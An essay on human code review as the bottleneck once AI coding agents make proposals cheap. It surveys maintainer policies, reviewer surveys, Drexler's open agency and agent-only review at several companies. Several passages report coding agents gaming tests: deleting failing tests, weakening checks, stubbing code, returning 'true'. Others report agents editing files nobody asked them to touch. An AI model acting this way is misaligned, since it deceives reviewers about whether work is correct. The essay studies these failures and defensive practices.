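# Human review as the limit on output when AI makes proposals cheap

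## What human review does, and what changes when proposals become cheap

In human review, a person examines a piece of work before someone decides whether to accept it. Journals review papers, and software teams review code. A proposal is anything put forward for approval before it takes effect. AI systems can now write proposals such as code changes, bug reports, mathematical proofs and plans much faster than people can judge them. Where a person has to approve each one, reviewers' available hours may come to limit how much work gets through. Most of the evidence comes from software, because programmers review in tools that record every comment and approval.

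### One change from start to finish

When a calendar program shows the wrong weekday after 29 February, a developer can work on a fix in a separate copy of the code, called a branch. The developer then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the branch, that is, to accept its changes into the project's shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a PR on the code-hosting site brings together a description of the change, the discussion, the automated test results and the "diff", which shows the lines added and removed.

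The tests show whether the program still builds and whether it gives the right answer in the cases they cover. A reviewer then reads the diff and comments on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and this repeats until the reviewer approves or rejects the change. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and copy, almost anyone can propose a change, but only a small group of maintainers, often volunteers, can accept or reject it. Many projects disable the merge button until at least one maintainer has approved the change and the tests have passed. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, an author can select as reviewers only people with write access to the code.

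In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed logs of about nine million reviewed changes made at Google between January 2014 and July 2016, before AI systems wrote much code. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Review was therefore a modest part of the job, at a company that pressed its developers to keep changes small and where author and reviewer were colleagues.

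A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and submits code changes with little human guidance. For the calendar bug, someone describes the fault in a sentence. The agent then makes the branch, writes the fix and a test, drafts the description and opens the PR, but this doesn't shorten the reviewer's work.

### What reviewers are there to do

Formal code review goes back to Michael Fagan's work at IBM in 1976. His inspections had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and took up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection. Authors and reviewers sat in one room and looked for defects. Most organizations have since moved to the lighter, tool-based review that the calendar fix went through.

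Finding defects is still the main reason people give for reviewing code, but it is only part of what reviewers do. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, sorted hundreds of review comments by hand, and found that the comments had less to do with defects than the developers and managers had expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work, and turned up alternative solutions. In the small Google survey by Sadowski and colleagues, only two of 44 engineers asked about a recent change said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable overall.

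One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told the researchers that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Review also made it likely that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge would stay if somebody left. Newcomers get the most teaching from review. Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues.

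A reviewer also judges whether the maintainers want the change and whether its design fits the rest of the code, and passing the tests settles neither question. The research organization METR examined this gap in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real open-source issues with an automated grader. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-generated PRs, and they would not have merged many of the PRs that passed the grader. Their decisions were hypothetical, but maintainers make the same kind of decision in their actual work.

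The last purpose is responsibility. At Google, someone who owns that part of the code must approve a change, so a second person has always agreed to it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists shared ownership among the benefits of review, along with a record of the reasons for a change, which someone may need years later.

Machine review, in which an AI system examines the proposal whether or not a person also looks at it, can serve some of these purposes without serving others. The system might catch a defect as reliably as any colleague would, but nobody on the team would know the code better as a result.

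### Writing used to cost more than reading

Kilo's *Code is cheap, review is expensive* describes the trade that open source long relied on, in which a contributor donated hours of scarce skill and the maintainer gave in return a review that took less time than the writing had. Kilo sells coding tools and has an interest in the subject, but the arithmetic does not depend on Kilo. Suppose a fix takes four hours to write and one hour to review. One full-time reviewer can then keep up with four full-time authors. If a one-minute prompt instead produces a fix that still takes an hour to review, it would take sixty reviewers to keep up with one author. These numbers are invented, but the result depends on the ratio of reading time to writing time, and coding agents have cut only the writing time. Saffron (2025), who maintains the forum software Discourse, describes the same imbalance in *Your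 vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, contrasting the few minutes a contributor spends prompting with the many hours, or even days, an engineer may need to understand the result.

The effort of writing a contribution limited how many were submitted and gave reviewers some information about the author. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* recalls that in the days of mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's habits, format the patch correctly and argue for it. (The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began joining Usenet discussion groups all year round instead of each September.) That effort did not guarantee good code, but it meant that most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project. It also kept out others who might have been useful.

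Signalling theory, which economists use when one party cannot check the other's quality directly, explains why this worked. A cue is informative when it is hard to fake. A clear description and sensible tests used to be such cues, because an author who did not understand the change would have struggled to write them. A coding agent supplies both with no extra effort from the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers may therefore be unable to infer effort, understanding or ownership from the code. The paper surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who did not treat AI authorship in itself as a reason for rejection. Their willingness to put effort into a review depended on whether the change was limited in scope, whether the author gave a project-specific reason for it and had checked it beyond the automated tests, and whether a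 person would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Respondents were describing what they would do, and they may behave differently under pressure. The paper calls the missing explanation, checking and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for it.

AI did not cause all of this. GitHub notes that maintainers were sorting through weak bug reports and the output of automated scanners long before language models. Authors can also restore the old balance by checking their work before they submit it. Saffron asks contributors to separate prototypes from PRs that are ready for review. They may share a prototype as a branch or a video but never as a PR, and they must have read every line of a PR and vouch for it. An author who follows this rule does much of the reading before the maintainer does. Where the rule works, it does so because the author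 spends part of the time the agent saved on that reading.

### Drexler's open agency

Software projects began receiving proposals that took little effort to produce, and they hadn't planned for them. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had already proposed in *The Open Agency Model* that AI be organized around such proposals. He contrasted his model with the unitary agent, a familiar picture in AI safety of one powerful system that has its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out. People may be unable to see such a system's plans and may have only one chance to set its goals.

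An open agency splits the work into roles. Suppose that the task is to build a factory.

1. People state the goal and the budget as a prompt, and several generative models each write a number of different plans.
2. Other models act as critics. They compare the plans, look for faults and explain the differences.
3. People choose. Drexler is explicit about this in a follow-up of 30 March 2023, *Role Architectures*, where "choice is a human function", with AI systems supporting it through evaluation and explanation.
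4. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a limited task, budget and schedule, while further systems monitor the results and people revise the plan.

One very capable model could fill all the machine roles under different prompts, as long as the model that writes a plan has no power to carry it out.

The scheme assumes that people will reject most proposals. Drexler starts by observing that a generative model gives varied outputs to the same request and that users discard most of them. If people accepted nearly every first proposal, the critics and the comparison would not affect the outcome, and the agency would act like a unitary agent, only slower. But choosing one plan out of twenty means spending time reading nineteen that won't be used. This hardly matters for the critics, since Drexler remarks in *Role Architectures* that cross-checks cost GPU time (the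 running time of AI chips) rather than salaries, but the people who choose still have to be paid.

The people who choose among plans also provide much of the safety. Drexler wants to be able to use models that only "usually" do roughly what people intend, and a harmful plan does no harm unless someone selects it. The agency is therefore about as safe as its selection, with the small steps and the monitoring as a second line of defense. A chooser who approves plans without reading them removes the first line, even though the diagram still shows a human choosing. Even a careful reader has limits. One commenter under Drexler's essay argued that a written plan is insufficient evidence of honesty, so researchers would also have to inspect the model's internal activity while it wrote the plan.

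Another commenter doubted that choosing achieves much for the effort. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Someone who could read four billion plans and pick one would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, whereas a single serious plan contains kilobytes. The commenter suggested showing people two plans at a time, asking which is better and feeding the answer back. This yields one bit for every two plans, or two billion bits from the same four billion plans. With sixteen plans, the two methods yield four bits and eight bits, but the gap widens quickly as the number of plans grows. This is a good argument against relying on selection to teach a system what people want. It has less force against selection as a veto, because refusing a disastrous plan takes only one bit and may justify all the reading.

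### Whether people can choose fast enough

A reader in the same thread raised the objection most relevant to human review, that an open agency might be too slow to stop a dangerous AI system and perhaps not "fast or cheap enough" to win the economic work that people want from advanced AI. An agency that waits for human review will lose business to a rival that lets its system act without waiting.

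An anonymous commenter answered the objections about cost and speed. Running many models to check one another might take ten to twenty times the hardware, the commenter said without giving a calculation, but users would pay for it wherever they are accountable for what goes wrong. The agency could also run in real time if its designers automated the choice of action. The objector answered that the diagram included people, who would slow the agency down. The commenter replied that an AI model could judge whether a plan met the users' preferences, and that people could not check the instructions for something like surgery by nanomachines anyway. The objector, who had assumed that "actual humans" would be consulted on each decision, then withdrew the objection.

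The objector gave in too easily. The reply keeps the agency fast by taking people out of the choosing step, the one role that Drexler reserves for them in *Role Architectures*. The result may still be safe, but its safety then depends on the machine that chooses. Someone else in the thread was optimistic that keeping humans in the loop would carry no considerable penalty, because they thought thinking could largely be separated from willing. They may be right, but a person has to do some of the thinking, including reading plans, to make a real choice. Nobody in the exchange had measurements.

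Programmers have since arrived at the same dispute in practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers write about review and found sharply opposed positions. Counting PRs does not settle the dispute, because the result depends on how the developer who set the agent to work is classified. In the paper's GitHub data, agent-written PRs get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

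There are three views to test against the evidence. The first is that people should remain the reviewers and that what reaches them should be limited, even if that means merging less than the agents could write. The second is that machines should do the reviewing, with people involved rarely or never. The third is that review may not be the limit that matters, and that we should look for whichever step is now slowest, because by Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job cannot make the whole job take less time than the remaining parts.

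## The case for keeping people as reviewers

People who want to keep human reviewers accept that nobody can read everything coding agents now write, but they disagree about what to cut. Some would send reviewers fewer pull requests (PRs) and leave the review mostly unchanged. Others would let more PRs reach reviewers but have authors and automated tools do most of the checking, so that reviewers mainly judge whether the change belongs in the project and the design is right.

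### Matching the reviewer's effort to the author's

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, argues for sending less work to reviewers. He helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, and for years he gave contributors the kind of review he would have wanted himself. He thought this was fair because contributors had shown commitment by learning DataFusion, its programming language and its procedures. By late 2026 he believed that most new pull requests (PRs) came from short prompts, with little or no checking by a person. One account opened 12 such PRs in under three hours. Lamb was paying more attention to these PRs than the people submitting them had, so he decided to match his effort to theirs.

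The scarcity of reviewers who understand the system is a stronger reason for this than fairness, since a useful fix is just as useful if it took only a minute to write. An hour spent reviewing one PR is not available for another. Lamb (2026) reports in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that longtime contributors often wait weeks for him and that larger projects, such as better planning of database joins, have slowed down. A contributor's effort also helps predict whether a review will be productive. Lamb's comments often get replies within minutes that look like unedited AI output, and neither side learns much. He can direct an agent himself, so a person who only carries messages between him and an agent adds work.

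He therefore plans to start with PRs from people who use the software, because they know which changes would help and can tell whether their agent got the change right. He also favors PRs from earlier contributors, PRs that other contributors have approved, and PRs from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. DataFusion separately limits how many PRs an outside contributor may have open at once.

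Lamb argues for human judgment because he still often sees AI-generated code that works as written but addresses the wrong problem, addresses one that nobody has, or only treats a symptom. Tests rarely catch this fault, and he concedes that people write plenty of such code too. For example, several people sent patches for the way DataFusion handles subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case and led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and began work on a general design. A reviewer who looked at one patch at a time might have approved them all.

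In another pull request, Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the comments in the code and restate them in the author's own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Lamb picked these examples himself, so they show what a knowledgeable reviewer can do but not how often it happens.

### Responsibility as a reason to read

Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that if pull requests (PRs) arrive faster than reviewers can deal with them, the backlog keeps growing, no matter how large a backlog the project will tolerate. Old PRs also lose value, because the surrounding code changes until they no longer fit and their authors may lose interest. One remedy is to let fewer PRs into the queue. For example, the maintainers of Pi, an open-source project, automatically close PRs from people they do not yet trust.

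This argument shows that something must change, but faster review would shorten the queue just as well as fewer submissions. Ronacher expects machines to review everything first, so that people see only what has passed the most critical review the best machine can give. He would still keep a person after that because someone has to take responsibility for software that others rely on, and a machine cannot. In his view, that person has to be able to understand what the machine produced.

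The last step is the weakest, and Ronacher gives a counterexample himself. After textile production moved into factories, the factory answered for bad cloth instead of the individual weaver, and it replaced the cloth. A software company could likewise compensate its customers and repair its product without anyone having read the code. Ronacher allows that things might change if people could "push accountability upwards", though he doesn't see how that would happen. But a new piece of cloth makes up for a bad one, while repairing software doesn't make up for leaked medical records. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to read changes that could do irreversible harm, and a much weaker reason to read a fix for the weekday in a calendar.

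OWASP, a software security nonprofit, advises teams in its voluntary *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to give every AI-generated change a human owner who answers for its correctness, security and maintenance. Under this guidance, a developer who has reviewed and understood the change must explicitly approve it before it is merged. The team should record who approved it and which AI tool and model version produced it. OWASP also warns against treating an AI system's approval as a substitute for human review.

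Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, set its rule on generative AI by a vote in August 2026. Under the winning proposal in *General Resolution* (2026), Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted output before they submit it, holds them accountable for the result, and encourages them to disclose the use of AI without requiring it. In the official count of 425 votes (Debian, 2026), the winner beat its closest rival, which had stronger wording on disclosure, by 203 to 148. An outright ban needed three votes in favor for every vote against and got 144 in favor and 257 against.

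OWASP calls for a developer's informed approval before the merge, while Debian's resolution makes the person who submits the work responsible for reviewing it. The resolution does not require a second reviewer, so a Debian contributor who carefully reads an agent's output complies with it.

Neither rule gives anyone more time to review. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* says that review was already the safeguard and that teams cut it short when volume rises. The article draws on an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 repositories, 50 of them using AI coding tools. Line for line, the AI-generated code was no worse than human code, but there was so much of it that the first steps teams dropped were reading, running and arguing about code. Lamb similarly reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve PRs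 solely because a coding agent has approved them. Anyone who wants approval to mean that a reviewer understands the code must therefore reduce either the number of PRs or the work each one takes.

### Moving the checking to authors and tools

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, wants to reduce the work. His company, Mergify, sells software that automates merging, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In Mergify's main code base, the number of PRs per engineer per working day rose from 1.3 in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026, while reviewers could handle no more than before. He doesn't think that they should skim. He would sort changes by risk:

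- A routine update to an outside library merges automatically if the tests and security scans pass.
- A refactor, which reorganizes code without changing its behavior, gets a spot check if the tests pass.
- A person looks closely at changes that alter behavior, affect code that other parts depend on, or would be hard to undo.

Danjou also thinks a good reviewer works to make each recurring comment unnecessary. Automatic formatters, for example, ended a class of comments about style. Reviewers still have to ask, "is this the right approach?" A flawless refactor may still waste time because the company will drop the feature next quarter, and he says no AI reviewer will point that out. An AI reviewer with access to the company's plans might, so his example depends partly on what information people give the AI. He also admits that running seven agents in parallel makes his own judgment shallower.

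Several open-source projects have policies that define the author's share of the work. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires each contribution to the compiler project to have a human author who attests to its value, and to be good enough to justify the time spent reviewing it. Unreviewed AI output counts as an "extractive" contribution under the policy of webpack, a tool for packaging website code, because it creates work for the maintainers. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

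In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn, almost half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written PRs. Before starting on such a PR, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting a PR off was a vague or generic AI-written description, cited by 64.9%. Authors can meet all these requirements without taking any of the reviewer's time.

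The evidence reviewers need before they approve a change is harder to hand over. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked matched questions about human-written and AI-written PRs. Their sample is identical to the other paper's, down to the number of respondents from each of the largest countries, so the two should count as one body of evidence. Of the respondents, 52.7% had high or very high initial trust in human-written code, against 15.5% for AI-written code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written code. If part of a change remained uncertain, 19.4% would block a human-written PR and 43.9% would block an AI-written one.

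The result hardest to reconcile with shifting the checking to authors is how reviewers decide they have verified enough. For human-written PRs, 28.5% said they had verified enough once they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 55.2% for AI-written PRs. An author's evidence may get a PR into review, but these reviewers still expect to do much of the thinking.

Danjou's sorting has a similar difficulty. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

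| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

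The refactor, which Danjou would spot-check, shows the largest drop. The reviewers have a point, because the author of a refactor claims that nothing else has changed, and tests can confirm this only for the cases they cover. Teams with thorough tests can follow Danjou's approach more safely than others. He would agree, since he regards distrust of automatic merging for trivial changes as a sign of poor tests.

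Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps in the table as upper bounds on the effect of authorship, because respondents always answered about human-written code first and the questions about AI-written code emphasized explanation more. They cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers may be less suspicious in practice than they report, and keeping changes simple may prevent more mistaken approvals than suspicion does.

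### Newcomers and good work turned away

A maintainer who closes a PR unread cannot know whether it was any good, and people without a track record have the most to lose. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits, or recorded changes. A project that turned them away would lose little code but many contributors. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the estimated rate without pressure from AI contributions. Either stricter maintainers or worse submissions could explain the difference.

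Lamb concedes that newcomers cannot build a record if maintainers put them last, but says he is confident that motivated contributors will find a way. He also has a stronger argument than that hope. He used to put newcomers first because the project was short of people to write code, and teaching them was an investment. Code is no longer scarce, and learners can now get faster help from an AI system than from an overworked maintainer. Supporters of the failed ban in Debian's vote went further, arguing that newcomers who depend on AI never learn how the project works and so cannot replace the developers who burn out. If they are right, reviewing these newcomers' work would not produce future maintainers.

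These replies apply only to newcomers who would not have learned. A rule based on account age also delays newcomers who would have learned. This is a serious problem on Lamb's own terms, because he wants to protect the supply of reviewers who understand the system, and every one of them was once new to it. A project that saves review time this year could have fewer reviewers in five years. However, Lamb plans to give most of his attention to people who use DataFusion and want to understand it better, which may be enough if he can recognize them early.

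The survey suggests a better way to recognize credible newcomers. When judging the credibility of a newcomer's AI-written PR, 82.4% of respondents rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly important, but only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile. If they suspected that a newcomer's PR was low-effort, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show an understanding of the change before review, and 12.6% would close the PR if it looked like unmodified AI output. Rahman and colleagues recommend that maintainers always explain to newcomers what is missing and how to proceed, so that they can try again.

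Judging contributors by their answers is fairer than judging them by their accounts, but it takes more work. A script can check an account's age instantly, whereas somebody has to read the answers, and a coding agent can write those too. According to the paper, project policies rely more on aggressive closure than its respondents' answers would suggest. Respondents may have wanted to appear generous, or projects may become stricter once the queue is long.

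### Evidence written by the same agent

Shifting the checking to authors works only if their evidence is reliable, and an agent can produce evidence as easily as code. OWASP warns that agents get tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail, weakening what they check, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. An agent asked to fix the calendar's weekday could write a test that expects whatever the program now displays, so the test would pass with the weekday still wrong. OWASP concludes that passing tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

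That is a little too strong, because a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows that the behavior has changed, whoever wrote the test. Some survey respondents asked for this kind of test. The reviewer must still decide whether the test checks for the right answer. In the calendar example, that means looking up one date, which is easier than following the fix but leaves the other dates unchecked.

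People who hold this view can therefore reply that authors should supply evidence that is easier to check than the code itself. In one of Lamb's examples, a PR that changed DataFusion's behavior began with more than 1,200 lines of tests and code. The version that the maintainers merged had 191 lines and made the change in behavior easy to see. The revision took several rounds, so the first author to work this way may not save the maintainers any work. The maintainers will save work if contributors learn the format and use it from the start.

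Reviewers also can't rely entirely on the author's account of a change. Agents often edit files that nobody asked them to touch, and OWASP says that reviewers who have the original request in mind miss those edits. It advises reviewers to go through every file and never to approve a change on its description alone. Following this advice means doing more than judging purpose and design. Automated checks can flag files outside the requested scope without relying on the agent's description.

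### What would count against the view

Lamb accepts that human review of code may eventually become unnecessary, but he has yet to come across a useful system in everyday service whose code agents write, check and look after with little review by people. One such system running reliably for years would be strong evidence against his view, but a short trial would not be, because it couldn't show whether agents can maintain a system as it changes. However, Lamb is only one maintainer, and companies don't have to publish how they review their code, so the fact that he doesn't know of an example is weak evidence that none exists.

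Danjou's division of labor would no longer be justified if AI reviewers that had seen a project's plans rejected pointless or misguided changes as reliably as its maintainers do. Ronacher's argument would fail, even without accountable machines, if companies accepted liability for code that none of their employees had read and their users were no worse off for it. The case for limiting submissions would be weaker if, some years later, projects that did so had fewer active maintainers than similar projects that did not.

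Proof that many human approvers hardly read what they approve would discredit OWASP's approval rule as a safeguard, but it would strengthen Lamb's argument for sending reviewers fewer PRs.

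## The case for letting machines review

If human approvers hardly read what they approve, a project can send them fewer pull requests (PRs), as Lamb does, or stop asking for their approval. Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues for the latter in *The End of Code Review*. He would have one coding agent review what another wrote, and call in a person only when the reviewing agent's confidence is low or the change crosses a set risk threshold. The paper contains no new experiment and bases its three claims on other people's results. Some of the claims have much more data behind them than others.

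### What the three claims rest on

The best supported claim is that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost than people. Monperrus cites SWE-bench, on which the best systems went from resolving under 2% of real GitHub issues to more than 70% in roughly two years. But SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix a bug, while a reviewer has to judge somebody else's fix. His main evidence on reviewing itself comes from papers from 2022 and 2023, which report that models looked for the same kinds of defect as people and, on a good part of one test set, wrote comments as useful as a trained reviewer's. Today's models are much stronger, which if anything helps his case.

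His case is weaker on the other goals. He predicts that explanations written on demand will spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's remarks, but cites no test of this. He lists team awareness as a goal but never argues that agents can provide it. He grants that teams would lose informal conversation and would need pair programming or mentoring to replace it.

Monperrus next claims that letting agents write code while requiring people to approve it is a "dead end". His argument rests partly on the arithmetic behind Ronacher's growing backlog, which he expects to lengthen in proportion to the productivity gain. He also says that human approval of agent-written code has become a rubber stamp, but he cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Salesforce provides better support. During a surge of AI-generated code, its engineers saw signs that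 reviewers "were no longer meaningfully engaging with changes". They still concluded that AI review alone was not sufficient.

The claim that mandatory human review now costs more than it is worth rests only on argument. Monperrus reasons that agents leave fewer and fewer defects for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as ever, but he merely asserts that the cost already exceeds the benefit. He says review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours and cites the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues, but that study's average of 3.2 hours is only 8% of a 40-hour week. He gives no figure for the benefit. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, and one in 200 finds a serious defect the agents missed, each such defect costs $20,000 to find. That is a low price for preventing a leak of medical records, but far too high for preventing a misplaced button.

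Monperrus partly accepts this, since he would still require human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Danjou would also merge routine library updates without anyone reading them. The two therefore disagree mainly about ordinary features and bug fixes, where Monperrus thinks an agent's approval is enough.

### StrongDM's scenarios

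A three-person team at the security company StrongDM has gone further than Monperrus recommends. Its rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code, according to McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team in July 2025. The team was building software to manage users' permissions across connected services, which most people would call high-risk. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it.

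The team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents cheated, as OWASP warns they do. One trick was to write a function that always returns "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. So the team wrote scenarios that each describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base so that the agents wouldn't see them. A language model judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

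To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team needed services it could use without limits and break without harm, so it built working copies of Slack, Jira, Okta and three Google products. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that agents wrote the copies from each service's public documentation. An agent could misread the documentation in the same way when it writes the copy and when it writes the product. Every scenario would then pass, but the product would fail on the real Slack. A team member later explained that the team had required the copies to work with popular, publicly available client libraries, which provides a check from outside its own agents.

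People at StrongDM still specify what the software is for and handle what the company's *Factory* calls "systems-level correction". McCarthy says the approach works but gives no figures for defects, outages or customers. Willison saw working demonstrations, and the team has published about 32,000 lines of code for one tool.

McCarthy also says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for model use, has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. Only part of that money goes to machine review, since it pays for writing as well as checking, but advocates still have to calculate whether machine review lowers costs.

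### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including tests and documentation. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, requests reviews from other agents and revises until all the agents approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and over time the team shifted almost all review to agents. The podcast Latent Space later interviewed Lopopolo in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* and billed the project as "0% human review".

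Besides reading code, a Codex agent can start its own copy of the application, click through it in a browser, consult the logs, and record videos of a bug before and after the fix. Automatic rules restrict which parts of the code may depend on which others. Few checks can block a merge, because Lopopolo considers it worse to wait than to correct mistakes later. He says having so few would be irresponsible if the agents produced less. It also helps that the product is an internal beta, where a mistake that lasts a day does little harm beyond annoying colleagues.

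Lopopolo reports that a team that grew from three engineers to seven produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged PRs in five months. He estimates that doing this by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, as have some outside testers. Like McCarthy, he gives no defect rate.

Lopopolo reports that agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones, and that for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now do this, and most of their clean-up pull requests take a person under a minute to review. People still choose priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes. As output grew, their capacity to do that checking became the bottleneck. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without similar investment, and he doesn't know whether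 the design will stay coherent over years.

### Anthropic's gradual withdrawal

The Claude Code team at Anthropic comes closest to what Monperrus proposes. Team member Cat Wu describes the process in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped requiring human review of files where Claude was catching "100% of the issues". After more than six months, Claude alone reviews many changes to the product's outer layers, while a human code owner still reviews every change to the most critical parts. When a PR causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer must pass. This is a sensible way to build trust, although the 100% figure can only count issues that somebody noticed.

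Another Anthropic team kept human review of every change but made it less thorough. In five months, seven engineers replaced Git, the company's version control system, with their own, called Scion. According to a company post quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*, the engineers review every change request for its intent, without reading every line. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, reports that merges across the company rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Anthropic now concentrates its automated testing between merge and release, which makes the merge less important as a checkpoint. Bennison (2026), in *What’s the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?*, sees the 30,000 merges as the result of a company using AI for everything, and warns that nobody will understand the code. The Scion team's practice is less extreme than that,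 though a reviewer who reads only for intent won't know the code well either.

A two-week sprint in August shows how many changes human approval can let through. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that people approved every change, and that Anthropic says none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. At ten minutes each, 3,000 approvals would have taken 500 hours, or about six people working full time for the whole sprint. So either the team spent many hours on approval or most approvals were quick. The work also suited machine checking unusually well, because the agents had a speed to beat and automatic tests could reject any change that made the product slower.

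Anthropic gives customers stricter advice than its own Claude Code team follows. Its guidance on AI in PR review says that the AI's findings should not approve or block a PR, and that a human code owner must approve the PR after judging its intent and risk. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also describes approval as "still a human call". The stricter rule makes sense because a new customer has no six-month record of what the reviewer misses.

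### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own change may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an agent that repeated its original errors when it reviewed its own work. It also cites a study of model-written tests in which the models' errors clustered tightly while human errors varied widely. The tests concentrated on failures typical of models and neglected the kinds that people make. This gap matters less when models write all the code, because the failures to look for are then the ones typical of models.

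Monperrus raises the objection himself. He proposes using several independent agents, preferably built on different models, and merging only if all of them approve. How well this works depends on how often the agents miss the same defects. If three reviewers each miss 20% of defects, only 0.8% get past all three when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same ones.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether AI models could find security flaws in their own code. Each model reviewed code it had written, from a set of 89 samples that an automated theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable. The models flagged 70 of the samples (78.7%), so a model can apparently catch most of its own mistakes when asked to look, though the models missed about one in five. However, because every sample was vulnerable, a model that flagged all code would have scored 100%.

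*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models systematically judge correct code to have failed its requirements. Monperrus's rule of unanimous approval would make such false alarms more frequent. If each of three reviewers independently objected to 10% of correct changes, about 27% of correct changes would draw at least one objection, and people might have to settle many of these objections.

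Reviewers can be more or less independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes between review by the same model in the same conversation, by the same model in a fresh conversation, and by a different model. It cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models that corrected themselves without outside feedback became less accurate. The agents at OpenAI and StrongDM do get outside feedback, because they run the software and see the results. Such feedback is the advocates' best answer to the objection, at least for faults that show up when the program runs.

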